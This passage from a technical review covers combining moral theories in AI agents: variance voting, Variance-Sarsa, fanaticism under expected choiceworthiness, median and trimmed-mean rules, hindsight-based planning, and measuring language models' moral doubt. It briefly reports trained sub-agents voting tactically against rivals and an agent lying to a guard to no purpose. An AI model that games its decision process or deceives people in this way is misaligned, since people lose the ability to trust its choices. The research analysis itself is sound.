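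Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the sub-agents had adapted too closely to their opponents, so they ran another experiment. In every training episode, they randomly assigned each sub-agent to utilitarianism, deontology or an altered deontology with the penalties for pushing and switching swapped. When the test paired the utilitarian and deontological sub-agents, the agent sometimes switched. Tactical voting therefore explains at least part of the flaw. Sub-agents might also use worse tactics, such as steering towards situations that threaten a disaster by a rival's standards, so that the rival uses up its budget preventing it. Ecoffet and Lehman raised this possibility but didn't test for it.

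### Variance voting

Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from each theory's Q-values. The Q-values can't be used directly as votes because they have the same scale problem as the rewards. Adding a constant to all of a theory's Q-values also leaves its preferences unchanged, so the method needs a principled way to choose both a multiplier and a constant.

It subtracts the average and divides by the typical spread. Let k be the number of actions, and let μᵢ(s) be the average of theory i's Q-values over the actions available in state s. The variance for theory i is then

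σᵢ² = E_s[ (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))² ]

where E_s averages over the states that the agent encounters under its policy. In each state the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

The constant ε is tiny (10⁻⁶) and prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions everywhere.

Philosophers had already argued for dividing by the spread in one-off choices, but an agent that makes a series of choices has a different spread for each state. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variances across states, and they derive this average from Nash voting. They suppose that every sub-agent casts votes of the form (Q − β)/α, choosing only α and β, and that each vote uses up its square from the sub-agent's budget. Changing β shifts the votes for all actions equally, so it changes how much of the budget is used but not the outcome. Setting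 β to the average Q, μ, uses the least. The sub-agent then makes α as small as its budget allows, because a smaller α means larger votes. This smallest α is the square root of the average variance. The derivation treats the sequence of states as fixed, although the votes help determine which state the agent reaches next. Ecoffet and Lehman call this a strong simplifying assumption.

A small example shows how the method responds to stakes. Suppose that either 2 or 10 people are at risk, with equal chance, and that the agent makes one decision, to divert the trolley or do nothing. When X is 2, the utilitarian values are −1 and −2. Their average is −1.5, each is 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.25. When X is 10, the values are −1 and −10, each 4.5 away from their average of −5.5, and the variance is 20.25. The average variance is (0.25 + 20.25)/2 = 10.25, which has a square root of 3.202.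 The deontological values are always −1 and 0, so the variance is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5. Dividing the distances by these square roots gives the votes:

| | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, X = 2 | 0.156 | −0.156 |
| Utilitarianism, X = 10 | 1.406 | −1.406 |
| Deontology, either case | −1 | 1 |

With a utilitarian credence of c, the agent diverts the trolley from ten people when 1.406c is greater than 1 − c, which happens when c is above 1/2.406, or about 0.42. It diverts the trolley from two people only when c is above 1/1.156, or about 0.87. An agent with a credence of 0.6 will therefore divert the trolley to save ten people but not to save two. Multiplying the deontological values by ten would also multiply their spread by ten, so the votes and both thresholds would not change.

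However, the thresholds depend on the mix of situations. If the number at risk, X, were always 10, or always 2, the utilitarian votes would be 1 and −1, and the threshold would be 0.5. If X could be anything from 1 to 10 with equal probability, as in the training runs, the threshold for saving ten people would be about 0.37. Variance voting compares the stakes of a decision only with those of the same theory's other decisions. Proportional say requires this, but it means that a designer can change whether the agent saves the same ten people by adding low-stakes episodes to the training. Variance voting therefore depends on the choice of training situations, which is at least easier to discuss than the arbitrary choice of units in MEC.

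In the experiments, the agent using variance voting diverted the trolley more readily as X grew, even with a single decision per episode. In the double trolley problem, it chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. By the same arithmetic, if ten people are always on the main track, the agent switches at any utilitarian credence between 0.23 and 0.88. It pushes the man at higher credences and does nothing at lower ones.

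### Learning values under a shared policy

Ordinary Q-learning can give inaccurate Q-values here because no single theory controls the agent. It updates the estimate for an action using the reward just received plus the value of the best action at the next step. If each theory's Q-values were learned this way, they would be calculated as though that theory would win every later vote. Researchers who study groups of learning agents call this mistake the illusion of control.

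The guard problem shows the harm. Five people are on the track, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the large man. Under Q-learning, the utilitarian value of lying is −1, because the best next action is to push the man, and the value of not lying is −5, so the utilitarian vote for lying is strong. Deontology rates lying as bad but much less bad than pushing, so its vote against the lie is weak and the agent lies. At the next step, deontology votes strongly against pushing and wins. The agent has told a lie and saved nobody, which a utilitarian considers no better than doing nothing and a deontologist considers worse. Agents trained with Q-learning did this in many cases.

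Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the mistake by moving each estimate towards a different target:

yᵢ = Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the combined policy takes in the next state, whichever theory favors it. Updating on the action taken is a standard technique called Sarsa, so Ecoffet and Lehman named the algorithm Variance-Sarsa. With this target, if deontology is going to win the vote on pushing, lying and not lying both have a utilitarian value of −5, so utilitarianism has no reason to vote for either. Agents trained this way rarely told the pointless lie, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the cases where they did to imperfect training.

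### The doomsday option

Variance voting meets the Pareto condition. If every theory gives A a higher value than B, every term in the weighted sum is higher for A, so the total is too. By Arrow's theorem, it must then violate independence in some cases. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this by adding the doomsday action to the classic trolley problem. Doomsday is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so neither theory would choose it.

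Suppose that ten people are always at risk. Without doomsday, the gap between diverting and doing nothing is 9 under utilitarianism, with a spread of 4.5, and 1 under deontology, with a spread of 0.5. Dividing gives 2 in both cases, so the theories pull equally hard and the agent diverts when the utilitarian credence is above 0.5. Doomsday leaves the gaps alone but changes the averages and spreads:

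| | Divert | Do nothing | Doomsday | Average | Spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −10 | −300 | −103.67 | 138.88 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 | −3.67 | 4.50 |

The utilitarian gap now counts for 9/138.88, or 0.065, and the deontological gap for 1/4.50, or 0.222. The agent diverts the trolley when 0.065c is greater than 0.222(1 − c), which requires a utilitarian credence above about 0.77. An agent with a credence of 0.6 would have saved the ten people before the doomsday button was added, but now lets the trolley hit them, even though it will never press the button.

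Both theories now use some of their voting strength against doomsday, and utilitarianism uses proportionally more, so it has less left for the trolley. The effect grows as the unused option gets worse. If doomsday were worth −3,000 under utilitarianism, with the deontological value unchanged, the threshold would rise to 0.97.

This flaw is serious because almost any machine that can move could do something terrible at any moment, so a real agent would nearly always have options like doomsday. The designer's choice of which terrible acts to include in the list of actions would also affect how much say utilitarianism gets. Removing options that every theory rejects would solve the example, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third theory that favors doomsday, even with a small credence, would bring the option back. They suggest calculating the variance only from actions that the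 current policy takes, but leave this for future work.

Nash voting handled the doomsday problem, since neither sub-agent has to use votes to block an action that the other doesn't support. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence in general and violates Pareto.

### Changing credences without retraining

Szabo and Modgil's firefighting robot had to adjust its credences on the spot, and a designer may also want to change an agent's credences after thinking further about ethics. Retraining for every change would be slow, so Ecoffet and Lehman give the credences to the neural networks as an input, alongside the state, and draw new random credences at the start of every training episode. After training, the designer can enter different credences and the agent behaves accordingly.

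The networks need the credences as input because a theory's Q-values depend on what the agent will do later, which depends on the credences. For example, lying to the guard is worthwhile for a utilitarian only if utilitarianism has enough credence to win the later vote on pushing. In variance voting, each theory's variance also depends on the credences, since an agent with different credences visits different states. A separate network therefore learns to predict the variances from the credences. Having the credences as input also made it possible to map the agents' decisions. Each map covers every combination of 300 credence settings and 300 values of X.

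The method can change the weight of a theory included in training, but adding a new theory requires retraining the agent. Credences stay fixed during each training episode, so the agent gets no practice with credences that change partway through. The input is a single set of credences for all actions, so it can't represent Szabo and Modgil's credence profiles.

The agent also learns nothing about ethics, whereas the one in "Cake or Death", a puzzle that David Abel and colleagues published in 2016, can ask a companion which act is right. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes the puzzle in detail. There is one true ethical reward function, and the agent doesn't know whether it gives 1 for baking three people a cake or 3 for killing them. It can act at once or ask first. If the wrong act has a reward of 0, asking doesn't reduce the reward and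 both possibilities are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first. This agent therefore has a reason to find out what is right before it acts, which an agent with fixed credences lacks. But it must trust the companion completely, and Knoks and Slavkovik object that the set-up implies that killing three people is the morally best act in one of the two states.

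### How reliable the training was

Each result comes from one training run of 10 million steps. Nash voting often failed to settle, and the boundary between the agent's choices kept moving during training. For the unstable experiments, Ecoffet and Lehman selected the map they judged closest to an equilibrium. With two double trolley problems in one episode, training was so unstable that they couldn't tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. Charging the square of each vote, which economists usually recommend, made the results worse, and the agent sometimes told the guard the pointless lie.

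Variance voting was steadier and oscillated around a solution only in the guard problem. Still, Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which it can never settle. Two theories have equal credence, and each prefers a different one of two paths by the same amount. Each path leads to a second choice that matters more to the theory that favored the path. Winning the first vote therefore increases a theory's average variance, which shrinks its votes, so the other theory wins after the next update. The same then happens to that theory, and the cycle repeats without end. An agent that chose between the paths by tossing a coin would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outlined Variance-PG, an algorithm that might learn to do this, but did not test it.

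The worlds were also tiny and the theories handwritten, and the program was given the exact number of people each outcome would harm. A robot in a house would have to detect harm before it could apply either theory, and Ecoffet and Lehman list classifiers for bodily harm, emotional reactions and broken laws among the tools still needed. Szabo and Modgil add that reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which can be disastrous where moral stakes are real. Training would have to happen in simulation, so the agent's choices would be only as reliable as the simulator's predictions of who gets hurt.

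### Other ways to combine the theories

Ecoffet and Lehman admit that their approach assumes some theories have no common scale. People seem to manage trade-offs between moral considerations, so a common scale may exist but be hard to find. One could ask people what an agent should do in various situations and work out the scale from their answers. *MORAL* (2022) does something similar for reward functions learned from demonstrations, by estimating their weights from people's preferences. It also divides each reward function by the total reward that a policy trained on that function collects. This division wouldn't be possible in the trolley problem, where the ideal deontological policy does nothing and collects a total of 0. Even where it is possible, adding a constant to every reward changes the result, unlike in variance voting. *Policy Aggregation* (2024), on combining the policies of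 agents with different reward functions, treats insensitivity to such changes as crucial and criticizes earlier methods for lacking it.

The framework lets each theory have its own discount factor, which can make the agent's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent adds up two theories with equal credence, one that never discounts and one that halves the value of an outcome with every step of delay. In ten steps, it will choose between option A, worth 1 to the non-discounting theory, and option B, worth 100 to the discounting theory. Now, B is worth only 100/1,024, or about 0.1, so the agent plans to take A. Ten steps later, B is worth 100, so the agent takes B, although it has learned nothing new. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves that this problem is general, and that a consistent combined reward must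 depend on the history of the episode as well as on the current state and action.

A designer could also avoid weighing theories by ranking them. The agent then satisfies the first theory as far as possible and uses the second only to break ties. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) adopts a ranking of this general kind for planning under several moral theories. Knoks and Slavkovik criticize another system that ranks its values strictly, because the relative importance of moral considerations can change with the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases the promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The agent that acts for ten people but not for two shows that variance voting allows such reversals. But Knoks and Slavkovik also expect moral reasons to come in different kinds and to be more than numbers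 that one can always add up. This objection does apply to variance voting, which reaches every decision by adding up numbers.

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) presents AMULED, a system that tries to replace the handwritten theories with judgments from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The designer first trains an agent to do a task without any ethics. The language model then judges the agent's possible moves from five standpoints (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice), which gives a set of probabilities for each standpoint of which move is best. AMULED combines these into a reward and uses it to train the agent further, with a penalty for straying too far from what it had already learned.

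The method for combining the standpoints comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It measures the conflict between two sets of probabilities, m₁ and m₂, using entropy:

D(m₁, m₂) = H((m₁ + m₂)/2) − ½H(m₁) − ½H(m₂)

This is 0 bits if the two standpoints agree exactly and 1 bit if each is certain of a different move. A standpoint that conflicts with the others gets less weight. This makes sense for sensors, because one thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but a moral theory that disagrees with four others may be the only one that is right. A theory's say is also no longer proportional to the designer's credence in it, and depends instead on how well the theory agrees with the others. Listing several similar theories would add voices to their side and also reduce the weight of a theory that disagrees with them.

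Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a room of 8 by 8 squares to fetch milk. It should pass through the squares of five crying babies to calm them and avoid the squares of six sleeping babies. In the second, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible, and rescue trapped grandmothers by driving through their positions. The robot receives eight numbers as input and the car receives six, although Dubey and colleagues describe such environments as complex and high-dimensional.

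A handwritten reward, +1 for a crying baby and −1 for a sleeping one, beat AMULED at fetching the milk. On the road, a handwritten reward led the car to chase grandmothers at the cost of many collisions and lane changes. AMULED balanced the goals better, though it still collided more often than the agent without ethical training. The sensor method also did better on most of the moral goals than a majority vote, an average, or taking the highest probability that any standpoint gave. But Dubey and colleagues took these goals from earlier versions of the tasks rather than from the five standpoints. A high score therefore shows that the agent did what the task designers intended, but it is little evidence of whether each theory got a fair say.

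Using a language model also introduces new errors. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a baby was asleep on the right and that waking it would go against its moral goals, then moved right anyway to get closer to the milk, even though moving up would have brought it just as close. In the driving task, the agent tended towards inaction under the consequentialist standpoint and rescued fewer grandmothers than under the other four, which a utilitarian would not expect from a theory that judges actions by their results.

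## Checking that an improbable theory does not take over

MEC is vulnerable to fanaticism, in which a theory determines an agent's choices even though the designer considers it almost certainly false. This can happen with the second theory that Ecoffet and Lehman hoped would restrain the agent.

Suppose a hospital robot has to decide whether to give a patient a blood transfusion. Under a welfare theory with a credence of 0.99, the transfusion is worth +10. Under a purity theory with a credence of 0.01, which forbids mixing two people's blood, it is worth −10,000. Withholding the blood is worth 0 under both. MEC scores the transfusion at

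0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = 9.9 − 100 = −90.1

so the robot withholds the blood. It would do the same if the designer cut the credence in the purity theory to 0.001, since the total would still be just below zero (9.99 − 10).

Values like −10,000 can come from using large penalties to represent prohibitions. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* uses a penalty of this size for a firefighting robot's duty to save anyone in immediate danger, and compares that duty to the ban on torture in international law, which holds whatever the consequences. Utilitarian values can be just as extreme if the designer counts everyone who might live in the distant future.

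### A formal definition

The paper first defines a group of theories as dominant if the agent ranks the actions exactly as it would with that group alone, but would rank them differently with only the remaining theories. The purity theory is dominant in the transfusion case.

Dominance is sometimes harmless. If two theories with equal credence disagree by equal amounts, a third theory with a credence of 0.01 can reasonably break the tie. The definition of fanaticism therefore requires that a takeover always be possible. For k between 0 and 0.5, a combining rule is k-fanatical if, for every list of theories and every set of actions, there are theories with a total credence of at most k that would be dominant if added. A rule that is k-fanatical for every such k is "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

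MEC is Pascalian because a theory with any credence c above zero can determine the whole ranking of actions. Suppose a new theory's top-ranked action differs from the one MEC currently selects. The theory assigns its lowest-ranked action a value of m/c, the next 2m/c, then 3m/c, and so on, where m is larger than any difference between the actions' totals under the other theories. MEC multiplies these values by c, which leaves m, 2m, 3m and so on. The gaps between these values are larger than any difference from the other theories, so MEC's ranking matches the new theory's. Anyone who can add a theory to the agent's list, at any credence above zero, can therefore choose values that determine what the agent does.

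Maximin, which picks the action whose worst score under any theory is highest, is also Pascalian. It ignores credences, so a sufficiently pessimistic theory always determines the choice.

### The median and the trimmed mean

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proposes two replacements, both adapted from statistics, where averages are sensitive to outliers. For each action, the highest median rule sorts the theories by the score they give it and finds the score with at most half of the credence below it and at most half above. If two scores qualify, the rule takes their average. The agent picks the action with the highest median.

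The highest k-trimmed mean is closer to MEC. For each action, the agent drops the lowest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of k, and does the same with the highest-scoring ones. It then adds up the remaining credence-weighted scores. With k = 0 this is MEC. The paper proves that added theories can always take over if their total credence is more than k, but not if it is k or less.

Both rules let the robot give the transfusion. The purity theory has only 0.01 of the credence, so the median score is +10. Trimming with k = 0.1 drops the purity theory and also leaves +10.

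The improbable theory seems to deserve some influence in the next case. An agent runs a shrimp farm and could save a little money by no longer stunning the shrimp before slaughter. Under a theory with a credence of 0.92, only human welfare matters, and the change is worth +1. Under a theory with a credence of 0.08, animal suffering matters too, and the change is worth −1,000. Leaving things as they are is worth 0 under both.

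| Rule | Transfusion | Ending stunning |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | −90.1, withhold | −79.1, keep stunning |
| Highest median | +10, give | +1, stop stunning |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | +10, give | +1, stop stunning |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.05 | +10, give | −79.1, keep stunning |

Many people would accept a trivial loss to avoid an 8% chance of doing something terrible, but the highest median can't account for this preference. Once a theory has a credence above 0.5, the rule ignores every other theory whatever the stakes, as the paper concedes. The paper suggests trimming with a moderate k as the likely compromise and leaves the choice of k to future work. In the table, k = 0.05 gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but only because one credence is below it and the other is above. Both cases attach a small credence to a large penalty, so someone who finds the purity theory's veto absurd and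 the stunning prudent is relying on a judgment about the theories that isn't in the numbers.

A designer who follows the paper's definition of trimming literally will also set the credences of dropped theories to zero without rescaling the rest, although the result in the paper's worked example assumes rescaling. The agent can then choose an action that scores lower under every theory. Suppose theories with credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 score action A at 10, 9 and 11, and action B at 9.5, 8.8 and 8.9. With k = 0.1, trimming drops both low-credence theories for A, which leaves 0.8 × 10 = 8, but only one of them for B, which leaves 7.6 + 0.89 = 8.49, so the agent chooses B. Rescaling fixes this case (A gets 10 and B about 9.4), but not every case, because different actions can still lose different theories. Trimming can also fail when two unrelated theories, each with a credence of 0.08, give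 an action a terrible score. Their total credence exceeds 0.1, so the agent drops only the theory with the worse score, and the other still dominates.

An improbable theory can also take over under the highest median, despite the paper's claim that this rule "completely" avoids fanaticism. The paper's definition counts a rule as avoiding fanaticism if it resists takeover for at least one list of theories, and the proof uses a list with a single theory. Suppose instead that two theories with credences of 0.495 each score an act at +100 and −90, and a third with a credence of 0.01 scores it at −1. The median is −1, so the agent refrains, even though the median would be +5 with the two main theories alone. The improbable theory determines the outcome because its score lies in the middle, even though its stakes are small.

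Both rules also compare scores across theories, so they need the common scale that MEC needs. Variance voting does not.

### Can decision theory supply a cure?

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that MEC inherits its problem from expected value theory, on which people should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted value. In Pascal's mugging, a mugger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if the reward is large enough, expected value theory recommends handing over the wallet. In the same way, a moral theory with a tiny credence can determine what MEC recommends if its stakes are large enough. Infinite stakes are worse, because the expected choiceworthiness of an act is undefined if an agent has some credence in a theory that gives it infinite positive value and some in one that gives it infinite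 negative value.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that whatever solves the problem for ordinary gambles will probably solve it for moral theories too. Baker doubts this and goes through the candidate solutions.

Some decision theorists cap how much anything can be worth. Total utilitarianism has no such cap, because each additional happy life adds as much as the one before, so any credence in that theory brings the problem back. The agent could apply a cap itself by converting each score x into 100 · tanh(x/100), which stays close to x for small scores and levels off at 100 and −100. This works in the transfusion case, where the robot now compares 0.99 × 9.97 with 0.01 × 100 and gives the blood. But the cap also hides differences between large stakes. Baker imagines one act worth 100,000 under a theory with a credence of 0.49, and another worth 10,000 under a theory with a credence of 0.51.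 Both scores become 100, so the agent picks the second act because its theory is more probable, even though its stakes are a tenth as large.

Treating very small probabilities as zero has a similar drawback. A lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of a penny would be valued like a penny with no risk.

Another proposal is to leave out any theory that one knows to be false. Baker replies that every theory has amplified versions, which give the same verdicts for the same reasons but with, say, a thousand times the stakes. No moral case distinguishes a theory from its amplified version, so nobody is in a position to know that the amplified one is false. A designer faces this difficulty too, because the purity theory doesn't settle whether a transfusion should score −10 or −10,000. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) also locates the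 problem in how rules like MEC assign values to options.

### What normalization costs a learning agent

Statistical normalization rescales the theories so that their scores have the same spread. Baker accepts that this prevents fanaticism but calls the tradeoff unacceptable, because the agent can no longer take into account that a choice matters more under one theory than under another. Baker's example is someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of the duty to help the poor and in Dudeism, a joke religion based on a film character, which teaches people to take it easy. Such a person should presumably put much more effort into helping the poor than into bowling, but normalization gives the two views equal influence.

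This objection applies less strongly to variance voting. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively measure the spread over the options in a single decision, so with two theories and two options, the theory with the higher credence always wins. Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over many decisions, which is why their agent could act to save ten people but not to save two. Their method responds to how a theory's stakes differ between decisions, but it would still give a Dudeist theory as much total influence as Singer's.

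The averaging also makes it possible again for an improbable theory to prevail in rare cases. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.01 ranks all options equally except in one kind of decision, which makes up a fraction p of the total. Its average variance is then p times its variance in those decisions, so its vote there has a size of 1/√p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the vote is 100, and multiplying by the credence gives 1. This outweighs a rival theory with a credence of 0.99 and the same variance in every decision, which contributes only 0.99. One can defend this as fair because the improbable theory has no influence on the other decisions. But a decision that rare may well be the irreversible one, so a designer who relies on variance voting should check such cases separately.

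### The case for accepting fanaticism

Other philosophers reply that avoiding fanaticism is difficult. One argument starts with a sure benefit, then moves to a 99% chance of a vastly larger one, then a 98% chance of one vastly larger again, and so on down to a minute chance of something enormous. Each step seems to be an improvement. Anyone who prefers the sure benefit to the final gamble has to deny either that every step is an improvement or that a series of improvements leads to something better. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism have serious problems of their own. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences do not run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance reasoning holds, and that any outcome can be made better or worse. It adds that a positive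 argument for even a weak version of fanaticism needs much more contentious premises. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) defends the common-sense view against arguments of this kind.

The trimmed mean illustrates the effect of rejecting a step. With k = 0.1, raising the credence in a purity theory from 0.100 to 0.101 changes its contribution to the total from 0 to −1,010. No plausible change in belief justifies such a jump.

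Still, Baker points out that people who accepted fanaticism would have to search for the theory with the highest stakes, which would lead them from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism, and then live by whatever they found. The objection is stronger for a machine, because its builders can't expect anyone to trust it if one entry in a configuration file can override everything else. The arguments for fanaticism show that every alternative has some flaw, but a designer can reasonably prefer an alternative whose flaw is known and occurs at a known threshold.

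### Judging plans in hindsight

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses hypothetical retrospection instead of adding scores across theories. In this procedure, which comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, the decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was right given what was known at the time. For example, suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has nothing to regret, because it knowingly took a good risk. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives.

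The formal model consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a fixed number of steps. The designer adds a set of moral theories and may rank some above others. Each theory can use its own kind of information. For utilitarianism the planner calculates expected utility, while for an absolute ban on theft it records only whether there is any chance of theft.

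A policy can lead to several histories, or courses of events, and each history provides an argument for the policy. Under a given theory, history h of one policy attacks history h′ of another if two conditions hold:

- h turned out better than h′.
- The policy behind h had the better prospects from the start.

The second condition prevents the planner from blaming a policy for bad luck. If a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack, the attack fails. A policy's non-acceptability is then

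N(π) = Σₕ P(h) · (number of attacks on h)

and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest value. The paper also describes N as the probability of ending in regret, summed over the theories, which is the same thing only if each history faces at most one attack per theory.

The test case is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. In the simple version, his next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Each death has a utility of −10, so stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4.

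Suppose utilitarianism and the ban on theft rank equally, and compare only the policies of waiting and stealing. Utilitarianism attacks the histories in which Hal waits and dies, which have a total probability of 0.84. The ban attacks the histories in which he steals, which have a total probability of 1. Waiting has the lower non-acceptability, so Hal waits. Multiplying all the utilities by 1,000 would change nothing, because the attacks depend only on which history and which policy is better. The method therefore resists domination by a theory that assigns very large utilities, but it also treats a slightly worse outcome the same as a catastrophically worse one.

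The experiments used a longer version, with 200 minutes until the delivery, ten-minute steps and a risk that Hal gets caught. He could also leave Carla money for the insulin.

| Theories | Result | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Both, plus a ban on theft, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
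| Both, plus a ban on theft without compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Unlike in the simple version, the ban does not stop the theft here. The ban can only attack histories that contain a theft, and Hal often dies before he can steal anything, because he has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. The fall from 0.237 to 0.147 isn't strictly a like-for-like comparison, because the paper's table lists Carla's welfare at a lower rank in the run that gave 0.147, so the fall may not be a reward for paying.

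The ranking also produces extreme results. If Carla's welfare comes first, no risk to her is acceptable, however likely Hal is to die. Because the ranking has no credences, a designer can't include a theory as a remote possibility. The theory must rank either equal to the others or below them.

The planning algorithm, MPlan, first uses a heuristic search to find the policies that no other policy beats on one consideration without doing worse on another. It then generates the arguments for these policies and picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. Designers can also set a budget for non-moral costs, for example to keep an investment system from bankrupting itself by donating to charity. The budget limits how much the system can give up to satisfy any theory, however high that theory ranks.

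With 286 combinations of state and time, planning took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. The heuristic saved little work, since the search still covered about 85% of the combinations in the runs without a budget. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible results per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps, and the planner has to compare each policy's histories with those of competing policies. The paper recommends the algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

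### Which compromises people endorse

Moore and colleagues found that people preferred multiplying benefits (the Nash product) to adding them up, but this preference depended partly on how the choices were presented. Where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash product's proposal in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's in 37. Each question had three options, so guessing would give 72. With charts, support for the Nash product rose to between 145 and 165. The charts helped people understand the task. In control scenarios where both rules favored the same proposal, participants without charts picked it in only 56 of 132 answers, when guessing would give 44, so the answers given without charts were quite noisy.

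The June 2023 version of GPT-4 favored the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But it did no better than chance in three of the four conditions of the matching control scenarios, so its apparent preference may not reflect any weighing of the benefits. Smaller models' answers were closer to chance throughout.

If credences replace group sizes, the Nash product raises each theory's score to the power of its credence and multiplies the results. This makes it very resistant to fanaticism. The score under a theory with a credence of 0.01 would have to increase by a factor of 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, to outweigh a doubling of the score under a theory with a credence of 0.99. However, a designer would first have to shift every penalty up to at least 1, and the size of the shift would affect the result. The participants were also all adults in the United States, so people elsewhere may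 prefer other compromises.

### Does moral uncertainty restrain extreme action?

Whether an improbable theory takes over depends on the combining rule. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), moral uncertainty can lead an agent to take an extreme action. Suppose an agent could shut down a city's power grid, and leaving it on scores 0. A welfare theory with a credence of 0.99 scores the shutdown at −1,000, and an anti-technology theory with a credence of 0.01 scores it at +100,000. The expected score is −990 + 1,000 = +10, so the agent cuts the power. If it had been certain of the welfare theory, it would have left the grid on.

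Under the highest median, a theory with credence above 0.5 determines the choice alone, so the other theories can neither cause an extreme act nor prevent one that it favors. Under the trimmed mean, a dissenting theory can restrain the agent once its credence exceeds k, but it can then also push the agent into an extreme act. Variance voting limits each theory's total influence, which gives theories with a substantial minority of the credence some power to restrain the agent in the decisions that matter most by their standards.

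A designer can test a particular agent by multiplying one theory's stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000, with the credences fixed, and recording when the decision changes. In the transfusion case, with the purity theory starting at −10, the totals for giving the blood are:

| Multiplier | MEC | Highest median | Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.8 | +10 | +10 | +0.98 |
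| 10 | +8.9 | +10 | +10 | +0.98 |
| 100 | −0.1 | +10 | +10 | +0.98 |
| 1,000 | −90.1 | +10 | +10 | +0.98 |

MEC changes its decision once the multiplier exceeds 99, the ratio of the two credences. The test should scale each theory in turn across many decisions, including some where the scaled theory favors a drastic act. An agent that never changes its decision may still fail, because it may be ignoring stakes that matter, as in the shrimp case.

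Scaling a theory's numbers in every decision only changes its units, so the test is worth repeating with the multiplier applied to just one kind of decision. Suppose the hospital robot uses variance voting, and both theories have the same stakes in every decision before the multiplier is applied. If transfusions make up one decision in 100, the robot still gives the blood at a multiplier of 1,000. If they make up one in 10,000, it gives the blood at a multiplier of 100 but withholds it at 1,000.

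## Eliciting doubt from a language model

A language model has no setting that specifies its credences, so researchers infer its doubt from its outputs. They read token probabilities, repeat a question, vary its form, ask for a confidence rating, let the model decline to answer, or code open-ended replies for hedging. Each method also picks up things other than moral doubt.

### Token probabilities in a forced choice

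In a forced choice, the model has to pick one of two options, and the researcher reads the probability of each. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, did this with 32 open models and dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine experiment. A self-driving car's brakes fail, and the prompt describes who dies in Case 1 and who dies in Case 2. Kwon and colleagues start the model's reply with the word "Case", so the next token should be "1" or "2". The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the logits l₁ and l₂ give the probability of Case 1:

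p₁ = exp(l₁) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂))

One measure of a language model's uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. This method needs only one pass through the model per question and has no sampling error, but it requires access to the logits.

The formula ignores every token except "1" and "2". If a model gave each of them a probability of 1% and gave the other 98% to the start of a refusal, the formula would still return 0.5, or 1 bit of doubt. Kwon and colleagues checked for this and found the two tokens together had 98.4% of the probability on average. However, starting the reply with "Case" makes a refusal unlikely, so the check doesn't show how often the models would have refused without that opening. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas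 in initial tests, and attributes this to built-in safety mechanisms.

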